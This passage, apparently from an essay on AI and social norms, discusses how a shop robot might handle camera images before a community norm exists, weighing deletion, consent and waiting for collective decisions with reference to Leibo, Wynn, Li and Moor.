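The robot could also abstain by deleting each image right after using it to steer. This resembles pessimism about unvisited states, but the purpose is to wait for people to decide rather than to guard against a mistake in the robot's data. Abstaining makes most sense when the alternative is hard to undo. For example, the shop can't take back images it has sold, but it could start storing images next month if customers agree.

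But abstaining also has consequences. If a child goes missing in the shop, a deleted image might have shown which door he left by. Sometimes the robot can't abstain. When the customer asks it to hold her place, either answer takes a side between the people who object and those who don't.

Asking someone first may not solve the problem. The owner can give the robot an instruction, but he benefits from the images. A customer can consent to being recorded, but she can't consent for the people behind her. The robot learns from their answers what individuals want or allow, but a norm exists only when people expect something of one another. The robot can still help people settle the question by collecting cases, setting out the options and pointing out where existing rules conflict.

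### Waiting for people to make a norm

Finally, the designer could wait until the community has made a norm, then have the robot learn it. Leibo and colleagues hold that a behaviour among strangers becomes normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval or disapproval encourages it. They argue that an individual acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers, but deliberate collective action can. For example, a city council could decide that shops may keep images for one hour.

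This approach doesn't require everyone to want the same thing. Leibo and colleagues think societies work despite deep disagreements because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They worry that aligning AI with a single set of values could impose one group's values on others. Customers who disagree about the camera may still accept the result of a vote, but they have less reason to accept a guess by the shop's language model.

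After the decision, the robot would need what Wynn and colleagues call *normative competence*, the ability to identify and follow a community's norms without having learned them in training. They argue that norms vary too much and change too quickly, sometimes within a single interaction, for training data to cover them.

The main objection to relying on this ability is that current agents don't have enough of it, as experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues showed. The communities in those experiments already had fixed norms and enforced them. A norm that is still forming will probably be even harder to learn, because people may disapprove of different things from one day to the next.

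People also can't disapprove of something they don't notice. Moor warned that most computer operations are invisible, and described a programmer who had a bank's computer deposit leftover fractions of a cent of interest into his own account. Customers can glare at a robot that cuts in line, but they can't see whether it is storing their images. An informal norm about storing images may therefore never develop, even if the designer waits for one.

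An institution with the power to inspect the robot's records could solve this problem. It could also publish an explicit rule, so the robot wouldn't have to infer the norm. But institutions are slow and can produce bad norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise harmful behaviour as well as cooperation.

The shop may open years before any such rule exists, and the robot will have to do something with its images in the meantime. Deleting them after use is the easiest policy to reverse. The owner can also post a notice at the door describing what the robot records and how long it keeps the images, so that customers know enough to object.
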